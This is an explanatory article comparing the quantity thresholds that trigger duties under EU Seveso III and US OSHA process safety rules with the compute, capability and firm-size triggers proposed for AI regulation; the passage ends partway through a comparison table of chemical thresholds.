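# Hazard quantity or firm size: what triggers safety duties in chemical law and in AI law

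## What is a hazard-quantity trigger, and how does it differ from a firm-size trigger?

In law, a trigger is the fact that brings a person, site or product under a duty. Safety laws need triggers because their duties are expensive and most people and businesses do nothing that would justify them. Chemical safety law in the European Union and the United States relies mainly on a hazard-quantity trigger, which is a set amount of a dangerous substance in one place. Many other laws rely on a firm-size trigger, which is a property of the company such as its number of employees, revenue or spending. Legislators writing rules for artificial intelligence now have to choose between these two kinds of trigger.

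Suppose a water-treatment supplier with ten employees keeps thirty tonnes of liquid chlorine in a tank at the edge of a town. A food manufacturer with twenty thousand employees keeps a few kilograms in cylinders to disinfect the water at one plant. Liquid chlorine becomes a toxic gas when it escapes. A breach of the supplier's tank could kill people several streets away, while a leaking cylinder at the food manufacturer would mostly endanger people in the same room.

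Suppose a law requires an emergency plan at every site with ten tonnes of chlorine or more. A small supplier that stores this much has to write a plan, while a large food manufacturer that stores less does not. If the legislature rewrites the law to cover every company with more than 250 employees instead, the food manufacturer has to plan for a disaster it could hardly cause, and the supplier no longer needs a plan.

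Regulators use both kinds of trigger, sometimes within one agency. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) excuses businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain logs of work injuries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a threshold based on the company. Coverage under OSHA's standard *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) depends instead on the quantity of chemical present. So the ten-person supplier could be excused from keeping some injury logs and still owe a full safety programme for its tank. The California report recommends that policymakers start from a rule's purpose. Headcount is a sensible measure if the aim is to spare firms that lack the staff to comply, but a poor one if the aim is to prevent a gas cloud.

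### Hazard, risk and proxies

Hazard is the capacity to cause harm, while risk also includes how likely that harm is. The EU's current law on major chemical accidents, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually known as Seveso III, defines hazard as an "intrinsic property" with the potential to do damage, and risk as the likelihood of a specific effect in a given period or in given circumstances. Thirty tonnes of chlorine is the same hazard in a sound tank as in a corroded one, but the risk is greater in the corroded tank.

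Legislators want to reduce risk, but inspectors can't measure it directly. They can measure tonnes, so a quantity trigger uses the amount of a hazardous substance as a proxy for risk. The trigger works only as well as the link between quantity and risk, which in chemical law is an assumption. In *The Seveso II Directive*, a guide to the previous version of the EU law, Wettig and Porter (1999) openly state the assumption that the risk of a major accident at a site rises with the quantities held there.

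A rule based on a proxy is under-inclusive if it leaves out dangerous cases and over-inclusive if it covers harmless ones. The 250-employee rule is both, since it leaves out the supplier and covers the food manufacturer. The ten-tonne rule classifies these two businesses correctly, but it would still leave out a nine-tonne tank beside a school and cover a ten-tonne tank in an empty desert. Any threshold produces some errors of this kind, because most risks vary continuously, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, and a threshold divides them at a single point.

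If a law covered every site that poses a serious risk, without using a proxy, someone would have to assess the risk at every site in the country to find out which operators must carry out risk assessments. A proxy avoids this circularity. Measuring the contents of a tank costs little, and the operator can work out the figure before anything leaks, or even before building the tank. An outsider can also repeat the measurement, so the operator isn't the only one who can determine whether the rule applies. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that many companies may do nothing if they alone decide whether a rule covers them.

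Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reject the proxy that most AI rules have used so far, but they don't object to proxies in general, which they write that the law uses "all the time". Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a trade-off between how easily regulators can measure something and how closely it tracks risk. They conclude that a crude proxy should trigger provisional duties that cost firms little, such as notifying a regulator, while costlier duties should depend on a better measure.

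### Three accidents behind the chemical rules

The chemical rules grew out of accidents, three of them above all.

On 1 June 1974 a cloud of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, exploded at the Nypro works at Flixborough in England. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that the blast killed 28 workers and injured 36 others, and that 53 people off the site reported injuries. More people would have died if it had not been a Saturday, when the main office block was empty. Two months earlier staff had found a crack in one of the plant's reactors. The company removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a bypass pipe without fully assessing the risks, and the pipe ruptured. *The Development of UK and European Major Hazards Legislation* traces the British approach to such sites to the work of the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards,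 which the government set up after the explosion.

Two years later, on 10 July 1976, a safety disc burst on a reactor at the Icmesa chemical plant near Seveso, a town 15 miles from Milan. A white cloud containing TCDD, an extremely poisonous dioxin, drifted off the site. HSE's *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976* attributes no human deaths to the dioxin, but many people fell ill. Thousands of animals died, and the authorities had many thousands more slaughtered to keep the dioxin out of the food supply. Wettig and Porter report that more than 600 people had to leave their homes and that doctors treated as many as 2,000 for dioxin poisoning.

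The dioxin released at Seveso formed as a by-product when a reaction ran out of control. The release amounted to kilograms, but dioxin can kill in microgram doses, so a single tonnage threshold for all chemicals would make little sense. Counting only stored chemicals would also have missed the dioxin, so Seveso III also covers dangerous substances that an operator could reasonably foresee forming during a loss of control.

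European governments adopted the first Seveso Directive in 1982, after almost three years of negotiation. In the early hours of 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide owned the plant. OSHA put the death toll at more than 2,000, and Wettig and Porter put it at more than 2,500. EBSCO's reference article *Toxic Gas Leaks from a Union Carbide Plant in Bhopal, India* describes thousands of deaths within a few hours and tens of thousands of people injured or permanently disabled.

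Bhopal led to changes in chemical law in both Europe and the United States. The European Community amended its directive in 1987 and 1988 to cover more storage of dangerous substances, partly because of Bhopal and partly because of a warehouse fire in Basel that poisoned the Rhine. In the United States, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, and *What is EPCRA?*, an explainer from the US Environmental Protection Agency, names Bhopal as the event that prompted it. The act already contained a quantity trigger. It required the agency to publish a list of extremely hazardous substances, with the amount of each at which local emergency planning would begin.

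OSHA investigated American producers and users of methyl isocyanate and concluded that its existing standards mostly covered routine daily exposure, not sudden large releases. In August 1985, a release at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people. More fatal explosions followed before the agency issued its process safety management standard in 1992.

Seveso III and the American standard both rely on a list of dangerous substances with an amount beside each. This amount is a "qualifying quantity" in tonnes in the European law and a "threshold quantity" in pounds in the American one. Seveso III now covers more than 11,000 industrial installations, according to the European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), and they averaged just under 22 major accidents a year in total between 2019 and 2022.

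### Training compute and frontier models

For AI, legislators have most often chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model of the kind behind a chatbot is an enormous set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model, adjusts the parameters a little to improve the output, and repeats this an immense number of times. Each round takes a great many additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, which computer scientists call floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is a total, like the distance a car has covered, whereas a computer's speed is a rate, which engineers give in operations per second.

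Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI data centres with a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 operations per week. At this rate it would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and ten thousand years to reach 10^26, the threshold in a 2023 American executive order that the government has since rescinded. Developers reach these totals by running thousands of chips at once. Leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At full rated speed that comes to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true total must be lower because chips never sustain their rated speed in a real training run.

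Raising the exponent by one also multiplies the cost by ten. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, at optimistic 2024 prices and excluding staff and experiments.

Developers passed both figures quickly. xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that the research group Epoch AI estimates used more than 10^26 FLOP, and the group projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites *New York Times* figures of 1.8 × 10^19 operations for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly 10^27 for its GPT-6 Astra in 2026. But according to a forum post by the pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. A reply to the post adds that the company's largest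 models may well have used more.

Which computation to count toward the total is partly a matter of choice. Training starts with a long phase called pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text and other data, followed by a series of refinements. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the refinements used little compute when they wrote (usually around 1% of the pre-training figure) and developers repeat them many times. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025, industry observers put the refinements at 10 to 20% of the training total. The usual definition excludes inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer questions.

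"Frontier model" is a looser term. Bommasani and colleagues use it for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Epoch AI uses it for any model that was among the top five by training compute when it came out. The two definitions often cover the same models but can differ. Under either definition the frontier moves, so a model can leave it without changing, whereas a figure in a statute stays the same until someone amends it. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, though statutes define the term more exactly. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted between five and ten in the United States in 2025.

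### Three triggers for AI

Legislators and companies can choose among three main AI triggers. The first is a compute trigger, under which duties begin once a model's training compute passes a set number of FLOP. Developers can estimate a model's compute before training starts, and generally do, because they have to budget for the chips.

With a capability trigger, duties begin once a model shows a certain level of dangerous ability, called the capability threshold. Testers might, for instance, measure how well the model finds software weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Several AI companies have adopted such thresholds in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out what precautions they will take and when. A model can be tested only once it exists, so the result comes later than a compute estimate and possibly too late for duties about how to conduct the training.

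A firm-size trigger depends on a measure of the developer. Headcount and revenue are the familiar ones, but spending on AI can also be used. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This is a measure of the company because it includes everything the company spends on such work. The cost of a single training run is also measured in dollars, but it describes one model, so Bommasani and colleagues class it with compute.

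Another possible trigger is impact, such as the number of people who use a model. EU law already uses this kind of trigger for online platforms, set at 45 million monthly users in the Union. An impact trigger is harder to apply to duties that should begin before release, when a model has no users to count. Legislators can also combine triggers, for example by imposing a duty only on companies that have trained a model above a given compute threshold and earn more than a given revenue.

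## How does Seveso III decide which sites are covered?

To find out whether Seveso III applies to a site, the operator draws the boundary of the establishment, works out the largest quantity of each dangerous substance that could be there at one time, and compares it with the two thresholds listed for that substance in Annex I of the directive. A site that reaches the lower threshold for any substance is a lower-tier establishment, and one that reaches the higher threshold is an upper-tier establishment with more duties. If no substance reaches its own threshold, the operator still has to check whether several of them together are enough for the directive to apply.

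### The site and what is on it

The European Union defines an establishment as the whole location under an operator's control where dangerous substances are present in one or more installations, including any infrastructure the installations share. A chemical plant with a reactor hall, a tank farm and a warehouse is one establishment, so its operator adds up the chlorine in all three.

The first Seveso Directive, the Council of the European Communities' *Major-accident hazards of certain industrial activities* (1982), applied its threshold quantities to each installation separately. A manufacturer had to add up the quantities at different installations only if they were close enough together to make an accident worse. Installations less than about 500 metres apart always counted as close enough. The 1996 revision, Seveso II, dropped this distance test and added up quantities across the whole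 establishment.

Seveso III excludes some places and activities regardless of what dangerous substances are present, including military sites, most mining and quarrying, offshore oil and gas extraction, landfill, and transport by road, rail, ship or pipeline outside an establishment. The directive can therefore cover a depot that stores chlorine but not the lorry that delivers it.

For each substance, the operator counts the maximum quantity that is present, or likely to be present, at any one time. A depot that usually holds six tonnes of chlorine but has twelve after each delivery counts as a twelve-tonne site. Raw materials, products, by-products, residues and intermediates all count, and so does anything that could foreseeably form in an accident, as dioxin did at Seveso.

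Operators and national authorities have disputed the details and taken some of their questions to the European Commission. The Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) collects answers agreed between Commission staff and the group, which advises the Commission. The answers are not an official Commission position, and only the European Court of Justice can settle what the directive means. One question concerned a warehouse with 20 tonnes of highly toxic substances, whose operator considered 16 tonnes exempt as goods in transit. The answer was that a building designed for storing dangerous substances is an establishment, and all 20 tonnes count because that much is there continuously. At an airport, kerosene in the storage tanks counts, but fuel in the tanks of parked aircraft does not.

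According to the Seveso Expert Group, a site can fall under Seveso III even if it exceeds a qualifying quantity only briefly, for instance for less than six months, because the directive contains no exemption for short periods. Operators whose stocks fall below the threshold for a while may prefer to keep complying, because otherwise they would have to restart the paperwork when stocks rise above it again.

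Even the maximum quantity depends partly on national practice. According to the same answers, countries may base it on the amount the operator expects to hold, the capacity of the tanks or the amount a permit allows. A 15-tonne chlorine tank that the operator never fills beyond eight tonnes could therefore be above the ten-tonne threshold in one country and below it in another.

### Finding the qualifying quantity

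Annex I has two parts. Part 2 lists 48 named substances or groups of substances, each with its own quantities. Part 1 lists 21 hazard categories, such as "acute toxic" and "flammable gases", for substances not named in Part 2. An operator checks Part 2 first, because a named substance's quantities generally override those of its category. If Part 2 does not name the substance, the operator uses its classification under the EU's general chemical labelling regulation. If the substance belongs to several categories, the lowest quantity applies.

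These are some of the named substances, with quantities in tonnes.

| Substance | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ammonium nitrate: compound fertiliser capable of self-sustaining decomposition | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Ammonium nitrate: fertiliser grade | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Ammonium nitrate: technical grade | 350 | 2,500 |
| Ammonium nitrate: rejected material, and fertiliser that fails a detonation test | 10 | 50 |
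| Petrol, diesel and other petroleum products | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Liquefied flammable gases and natural gas | 50 | 200 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Hydrogen | 5 | 50 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Methyl isocyanate | none | 0.15 |

Methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal, has no lower tier, so holding it triggers no Seveso duties until a site has 150 kilograms, when all of them apply.

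Annex I lists ammonium nitrate four times because its behaviour depends on what is mixed with it. Smeder explains in *Substances covered by Part 1, Annex I, of the Seveso II Directive* that pure ammonium nitrate is hard to detonate but forms explosive mixtures with many other materials, including fuel and sugar. Annex I separates the grades by their nitrogen content, the combustible material in them and their performance in tests. The strictest entry covers material that a factory has rejected or a customer has returned, since nobody can assume that it still meets its specification. A fertiliser plant with 1,000 tonnes of sound product is below that product's threshold, but it becomes a lower-tier establishment if ten tonnes fail quality control.

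The thresholds in Part 1 also depend on temperature and pressure. A moderately flammable liquid under ordinary conditions has thresholds of 5,000 tonnes for the lower tier and 50,000 for the upper. These fall to 50 and 200 tonnes where high pressure or temperature could create a major-accident hazard, and to 10 and 50 tonnes above the liquid's boiling point. The Seveso Expert Group considered a site with 5,000 tonnes of the solvent o-xylene in ordinary storage, ten tonnes at raised pressure and temperature, and five tonnes above its boiling point. It concluded that the operator should treat the three quantities as if they were three substances, which puts the site in the lower tier. If the strictest thresholds applied to the whole stock, the site would hold about 100 times the upper-tier quantity.

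### Adding substances together

A site can hold many substances, each just below its threshold. Annex I deals with this through a summation rule, under which the operator expresses each quantity as a fraction of its threshold and adds the fractions:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity of a substance on the site and Q is its qualifying quantity for a given tier. If the sum is 1 or more, the site belongs to that tier. The operator does the calculation once with the upper-tier quantities and once with the lower-tier ones.

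A site with 30 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia and 5 tonnes of chlorine is below the lower-tier threshold for each substance, which is 50 tonnes for ammonia and 10 tonnes for chlorine. But its lower-tier sum is 30/50 + 5/10 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the directive still covers it. Its upper-tier sum is 30/200 + 5/25 = 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35, which is below 1, so it is a lower-tier establishment.

Annex I requires the operator to calculate separate sums for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards. The directive covers the site if any one sum is 1 or more. Ammonia and chlorine are both toxic to breathe, so both count towards the health sum. Another site might hold 0.2 tonnes of phosgene, a poison gas, and 3 tonnes of hydrogen, which is flammable but not toxic. The phosgene contributes 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, to the health sum, and the hydrogen contributes 3/5,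 or 0.6, to the physical sum. The two fractions add up to more than 1, but they belong to different sums, so the site stays outside the directive.

A substance with several kinds of hazard counts in several sums. Chlorine, for example, is also very toxic to aquatic life, so it counts in the environmental sum too. In each sum it keeps its own threshold of ten tonnes, even when the operator adds it to unnamed toxic substances with a threshold of 50 tonnes.

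Under the 2% rule, operators may ignore a quantity of no more than 2% of the relevant threshold if it is kept where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site. Without some lower limit, they would have to count every bottle in the laboratory. For chlorine, 2% of the lower-tier threshold is 200 kilograms, so an operator can leave out a 150-kilogram cylinder in an isolated shed, but might have to count the same cylinder if it stood next to a tank of flammable liquid. The Seveso Expert Group reads the rule as applying to each location, so the operator can ignore the isolated cylinder even if there is more chlorine elsewhere on the site.

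The 2% rule is used only to decide whether the directive applies. The operator of an upper-tier site must still mention the small quantities in its safety report and explain why they pose no major-accident hazard.

### Where firm size would come in

None of these steps depends on the company's number of employees, turnover or assets. The European Union defines an operator as any natural or legal person who operates or controls an establishment or installation, so both a sole trader and a multinational can be operators. The ten-person water-treatment supplier, with its thirty tonnes of chlorine, would run an upper-tier establishment, while the large food manufacturer's few kilograms would not reach the 2% limit.

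The threshold quantities apply to each establishment separately, so a large company does not take on extra duties just because it has many sites. A distributor that keeps nine tonnes of chlorine at each of twenty depots holds 180 tonnes in total, but none of the depots is a Seveso site if they hold no significant amounts of other dangerous substances.

Once a site is in scope, how the operator must comply depends partly on its organisation. Under the directive, the safety management system must be proportionate to the major-accident hazards and to the "complexity of the organisation or the activities of the establishment". A ten-person firm can therefore run a simpler system than a refinery, but its size does not exempt it from having one.

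### What each tier has to do

Operators in both tiers must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. At any time, they must be able to prove to the competent authority, the national body that enforces the directive, that they have taken these measures.

The operator's first specific duty is to notify the authority of who runs the site, which dangerous substances are there and in what quantity and physical form, what the site does with them, and what in the surroundings could cause an accident or make one worse. For a new establishment, this notification is due a reasonable time before construction or operation begins.

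Operators must also report significant changes in quantity in advance. The Seveso Expert Group suggests that a 10% increase may well be significant in many cases, and that a smaller increase may be significant at a site with very large stocks.

Operators in both tiers must also write a major-accident prevention policy that sets out their aims, management's responsibilities and a commitment to keep improving. They must review it at least every five years and put it into practice through a safety management system, although lower-tier operators may use other suitable means that are proportionate to the hazards.

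The heaviest duty, the safety report, applies only in the upper tier. In it the operator has to demonstrate several things:

- The prevention policy and the safety management system are in operation.
- The operator has identified the possible major accidents and taken the measures needed to prevent them.
- The design, construction, operation and maintenance of the plant are adequately safe and reliable.
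- Emergency plans exist for the site.

The report must also give the authority enough information to decide what development to allow nearby. The authority examines the report and tells the operator its conclusions. For a new site, it does this before construction or operation begins. The operator reviews the report at least every five years and after any major accident.

Upper-tier sites need two emergency plans. The operator writes the internal plan, for measures on the site, after consulting the people who work there. Public authorities write the external plan, for measures outside the site, within two years of receiving the necessary information from the operator. The operator and the authorities must test their plans at least every three years. The authorities can decide not to write an external plan if they give reasons, usually that they expect no accident to have effects outside the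 site.

The public can find basic information about every Seveso site, including its activity, its dangerous substances and the date of the last inspection. At least every five years, people, schools and hospitals that an accident at an upper-tier site could affect must also receive instructions on what to do, without having to ask. Anyone can request the safety report and the inventory of substances, although the authority may withhold parts for reasons such as confidentiality.

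Inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years, unless the authority has an inspection programme based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. If an operator's safety measures are seriously deficient, the member state must prohibit the use of the plant or the part concerned. It may also prohibit use if the operator does not submit a notification or report on time.

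### How many sites there are

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) has the latest count, 11,059 establishments in the 27 member states in 2022. From 2019 to 2022, an average of 43% were in the upper tier and 57% in the lower tier. Applied to the 2022 total, these shares come to roughly 4,750 and 6,300 sites. The same 27 countries had 10,836 establishments in 2018. An earlier Commission report put the 2018 total at 11,776, but that figure included the United Kingdom.

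Germany has 34% of the covered sites, and France has the next largest share, at 11%. Many sites are not chemical factories. Power generation, supply and distribution account for 15%, fuel storage for 11%, and wholesale and retail for 9%.

The authorities do not always meet the directive's timetable. In 2022, they had not tested 21% of existing external emergency plans in the previous three years, which they mostly blamed on the COVID-19 pandemic. They inspected 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year and used hazard-based programmes for the rest. Nine member states reported closing down operations at a total of 67 establishments (0.6% of all establishments) because of seriously deficient safety measures.

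Most of the accidents that member states reported for these years happened at upper-tier sites, although there are fewer of these than lower-tier sites. This is consistent with risk rising with quantity, but it is weak evidence because the amount of substance involved is one of the criteria for reporting an accident. Sites that hold more are more likely to have a release large enough to meet that criterion, while a small release at a lower-tier site may never enter the statistics.

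### Where the quantities came from

The 1982 directive relied mainly on a list of about 180 named substances. It required full notification once a site had 50 tonnes of chlorine, 500 tonnes of ammonia, 5,000 tonnes of ammonium nitrate or one kilogram of TCDD, the dioxin released at Seveso. A shorter list set separate thresholds for storage away from a processing plant. For chlorine, that threshold was 200 tonnes, four times the figure for a plant that processed it.

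Later amendments lowered many of these thresholds. By the time Seveso II replaced the directive in 1996, the threshold had fallen from one tonne to 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate, from 20 tonnes to 750 kilograms for phosgene, and from 50 tonnes to 25 tonnes for chlorine. The threshold for TCDD has stayed at one kilogram since 1982, but it now also covers other dioxins and related compounds, weighted by toxicity.

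Seveso II made two larger changes. It dropped the distinction between storage and processing, on the assumption, as Smeder puts it, that the same quantity of a substance has the same potential for a major accident wherever it is. It also made hazard categories the main basis of the system and kept a shorter list of named substances for exceptions. Wood (2009), in *The Seveso II experience in the application of generic substance criteria*, attributes this change to governments finding it scientifically laborious and politically contentious to keep a long list accurate and complete. With categories, a newly classified chemical falls under the rules without new legislation, and a clean accident record alone does not exempt a substance.

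The Commission looked for a scientific basis for setting the categories' thresholds. In a study for the Commission, Marshall defined a threshold as the smallest mass of a substance that could cause a major accident. He estimated it from past accidents and measures of severity. Most of the thresholds for flammable and explosive categories are more or less based on his recommendations.

Thresholds were harder to set for toxic substances, because how far a poisonous cloud spreads and whom it kills depend on the weather, terrain and obstacles as well as the chemical. Bello found that an estimate would need elaborate computer simulations whose results held only for a particular substance in a particular scenario. Wood found "no clear explanation" for the figures that legislators chose for the toxic categories. She thinks it plausible that experts cautiously estimated the average minimum dangerous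 quantity for several important substances, perhaps considering past accidents or the size of the smallest containers. She calls the category thresholds "highly imperfect proxies for hazard potential".

The reasons for the named substances' thresholds are better documented, and only some concern hazard. As a toxic gas, chlorine would have had thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes, but legislators set them at 10 and 25 because chlorine is widely used and had been involved in 11% of the accidents in the Commission's database up to 1993. Bromine is classified as more toxic than chlorine, but experts judged it less likely to cause a major accident and gave it higher thresholds of 20 and 100 tonnes.

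Other thresholds reflect costs. Liquefied petroleum gas would have had thresholds of 10 and 50 tonnes as an extremely flammable gas, but the Commission proposed 50 and 200 to avoid covering too many sites. Legislators then extended these figures to other liquefied flammable gases to keep competition fair. Legislators also raised the lowest threshold for arsenic pentoxide from half a tonne to one tonne after objections that the old figure would cover too many establishments. Petrol has high thresholds partly because Europe's petrol stations could not have afforded the full requirements. Wood's table lists only "political reasons" for ethylene oxide and propylene oxide.

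A qualifying quantity therefore reflects a decision about which sites deserve special attention, not a measurement of when a substance becomes dangerous. Smeder warns that amounts smaller than those in the annex could cause a major accident.

### How the quantities change

Accidents have continued to expose faults in the list. After a fireworks explosion at Enschede in the Netherlands in May 2000, experts found that the general labelling categories did not describe the hazards of stored explosives well enough. Legislators replaced them with the United Nations classes for transporting dangerous goods. An ammonium nitrate explosion in Toulouse in September 2001 led to a review of that substance, and a 2003 amendment increased its entries from two to four.

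The thresholds for carcinogens moved in the opposite direction. Seveso II set them at one kilogram. The Council wanted the list to cover substances that might cause cancer after a single exposure, and the Commission asked a group of experts to identify them. According to Wood, the experts could not confirm that any known carcinogen did this, and had to choose substances by their potency and persistence in the body. Seveso III sets the thresholds for the listed carcinogens at half a tonne and two tonnes.

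The EU replaced Seveso II with Seveso III mainly because it was adopting a worldwide system for classifying and labelling chemicals, and the new categories did not match the old ones. *Application of GHS Substances Classification Criteria for the Identification of Seveso Establishments* (Gyenes, 2011) describes how a working group of officials, scientists and industry representatives compared the two systems. The group aimed to keep the existing level of protection and to avoid bringing in more sites unless the risk of a major accident was significant. It therefore recommended leaving out some of the new categories, such as flammable solids, which Seveso II had not covered.

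Acute toxicity caused the most trouble because the old "toxic" category overlapped with two of the new ones. Including both in full would have covered many substances that the old system classed only as "harmful". The final text includes the more toxic category in full, but the other mainly for substances that are toxic when inhaled, which is the usual route of exposure when a gas cloud escapes.

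The Commission can update most of the directive's annexes by itself to keep up with technical progress, but not Annex I. Changing a qualifying quantity requires new legislation by the European Parliament and the Council. So does removing a substance from the list, even if the Commission concludes that it could never cause a major accident.

The scope of the directive can change without any amendment, because Annex I relies on the labelling rules. When the EU reclassified chromium trioxide from "toxic" to "very toxic" under the old system, its thresholds fell from 50 and 200 tonnes to 5 and 20. Some in the industry argued that this could bring in many electroplating works that were not major hazards. Wood notes that even if they were right, nobody could exempt the substance without new legislation. Under Seveso III, a site that becomes covered without having changed its stocks has one year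 to send a notification and write a prevention policy, and two years to produce a safety report if it enters the upper tier.

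## How does OSHA decide which processes are covered?

The US process safety management (PSM) standard applies to individual processes rather than to whole sites, as Seveso III does. A process is any activity involving a highly hazardous chemical, including storage, together with the connected or nearby equipment that could contribute to the same release. The employer identifies the equipment in the process, finds the largest quantity of each listed chemical present in it at any one time, and compares that quantity with the chemical's single threshold. If any chemical reaches its threshold, the process has to meet every requirement in the standard, because there is no lower tier.

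### Two quantity tests

OSHA's current standard is *§ 1910.119 Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, published in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. Under one test, it covers a process that contains a chemical listed in Appendix A at or above that chemical's threshold quantity. The appendix lists toxic chemicals and reactive chemicals, which can explode or decompose violently, with thresholds between 100 and 15,000 pounds.

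Under the other test, the standard covers a process with 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms) or more of flammable gases or liquids on site in one location. Appendix A does not name most of these chemicals. A liquid counts if its flashpoint, the lowest temperature at which its vapour can catch fire, is below 100°F (37.8°C). If a chemical meets both tests, the lower threshold applies. Methyl chloride, for example, has a threshold of 15,000 pounds in Appendix A, but it is also a flammable gas, so its threshold is 10,000 pounds.

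OSHA (1994) confirmed in a letter to a law firm that the threshold refers to the amount in the process at one time. A plant that receives 1,000 pounds of chlorine every week and uses it up before the next delivery consumes 52,000 pounds a year without reaching the 1,500-pound threshold.

The Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *AKOSH Program Directive No. 24-04* (2024) reproduces OSHA's directive to its inspectors on how to apply these tests. For a toxic mixture, the employer usually counts only the weight of the listed chemical. A 2,000-pound solution that is half chloropicrin, a fumigant, therefore counts as 1,000 pounds, which is twice the threshold. For a flammable mixture, the employer counts the full weight, including any ingredients that do not burn. The standard covers the manufacture of explosives and fireworks in any amount. It applies regardless of how likely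 a release is.

### What belongs to one process

Connected vessels always count as one process, even when a valve between them is closed. OSHA does not let employers use engineering controls (such as shut-off valves) or administrative controls (such as operating procedures) to set the boundary of a process, because fires and explosions happen despite these controls.

Separate vessels also count as one process if they are located where a hazardous chemical in them could become part of the same release. OSHA's directive gives the example of two pressurised propane tanks holding 8,000 pounds each. No pipe connects them, but the dikes built to catch their leaks share a wall. A leak from one tank would probably form a cloud that could ignite and damage the other, so the employer has to add the two quantities, and the standard applies to the total of 16,000 pounds. If the same two tanks hold ammonia,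 OSHA sees no reasonable way for a leak from one to cause a leak from the other, so each tank counts separately and is below the 10,000-pound threshold.

Small containers can add up in the same way. A warehouse that stores shaving cream and hairspray is a covered process if the cans hold a total of at least 10,000 pounds of flammable propellant, since a fire could spread from can to can. One employer kept cylinders of hydrogen fluoride in racks at least 120 feet apart in an open warehouse. OSHA counted the cylinders together because a fire could engulf the whole building.

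For unconnected equipment, the employer may consider passive safeguards such as distance, blast walls and dikes, which work without action by a person or device. OSHA has no standard method for calculating a safe distance, so employers work it out case by case. Employers therefore have to judge which accidents are plausible before they know which quantities to add, even though the threshold itself does not depend on the likelihood of a release.

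OSHA (2007) interpreted "on site in one location" to mean contiguous areas under the control of one employer or a group of affiliated employers. This interpretation prevents a company from avoiding coverage by dividing its tanks among subsidiaries.

### Exemptions

The standard does not apply to retail facilities, oil and gas well drilling and servicing, or remote facilities that are normally unoccupied. OSHA applied the last exemption to a water-treatment plant four miles from the main facility. The plant used one-ton chlorine cylinders, each holding more than the threshold quantity, but workers spent only about an hour and a half there on an average day, plus some time on maintenance. OSHA had explained in 1992 that isolating a process from employees makes a release less likely to injure or kill them. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, wanted to extend the exemption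 to any facility where a major accident could affect no more than ten people. OSHA refused because workers might be present every day at such facilities.

Two further exemptions apply only to flammable substances. Hydrocarbon fuel does not count if the workplace uses it solely as fuel, for example propane for heating, unless it is part of a process with another highly hazardous chemical. Propane burned in an aluminium works' furnaces is normally exempt, but not if the works pumps chlorine into the molten metal from a connected store that exceeds the chlorine threshold.

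Flammable liquids also do not count while they are being stored or transferred at roughly atmospheric pressure, if they stay below their boiling point without refrigeration. OSHA thought they were less likely to cause a catastrophe in these conditions and already had a separate standard for them. A fuel terminal can therefore hold thousands of tonnes of petrol without being covered by the PSM standard, while Seveso III would cover it from 2,500 tonnes. The exemption ends if the operator starts mixing or blending the liquid in the tank.

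Other limits come from OSHA's jurisdiction and enforcement policy. The standard does not apply to a farmer's use of ammonia as fertiliser. Since 2000, OSHA has not enforced it at oil and gas production facilities, pending an economic analysis. At distilleries, OSHA enforces it only after a death or catastrophe. Federal OSHA has no authority over state and local government employees, although states that run their own OSHA-approved programmes may cover them. The federal standard could therefore cover a private water supplier but not a city waterworks with an identical chlorine tank, regardless of either employer's size.

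### The thresholds compared with Seveso III

Appendix A does not list hydrogen or propane, so their figures below come from the general rule for flammable gases.

| Substance | PSM threshold (lb) | PSM threshold (kg) | Seveso III lower tier (tonnes) | Seveso III upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anhydrous ammonia | 10,000 | 4,536 | 50 | 200 |
| Chlorine | 1,500 | 680 | 10 | 25 |
| Bromine | 1,500 | 680 | 20 | 100 |
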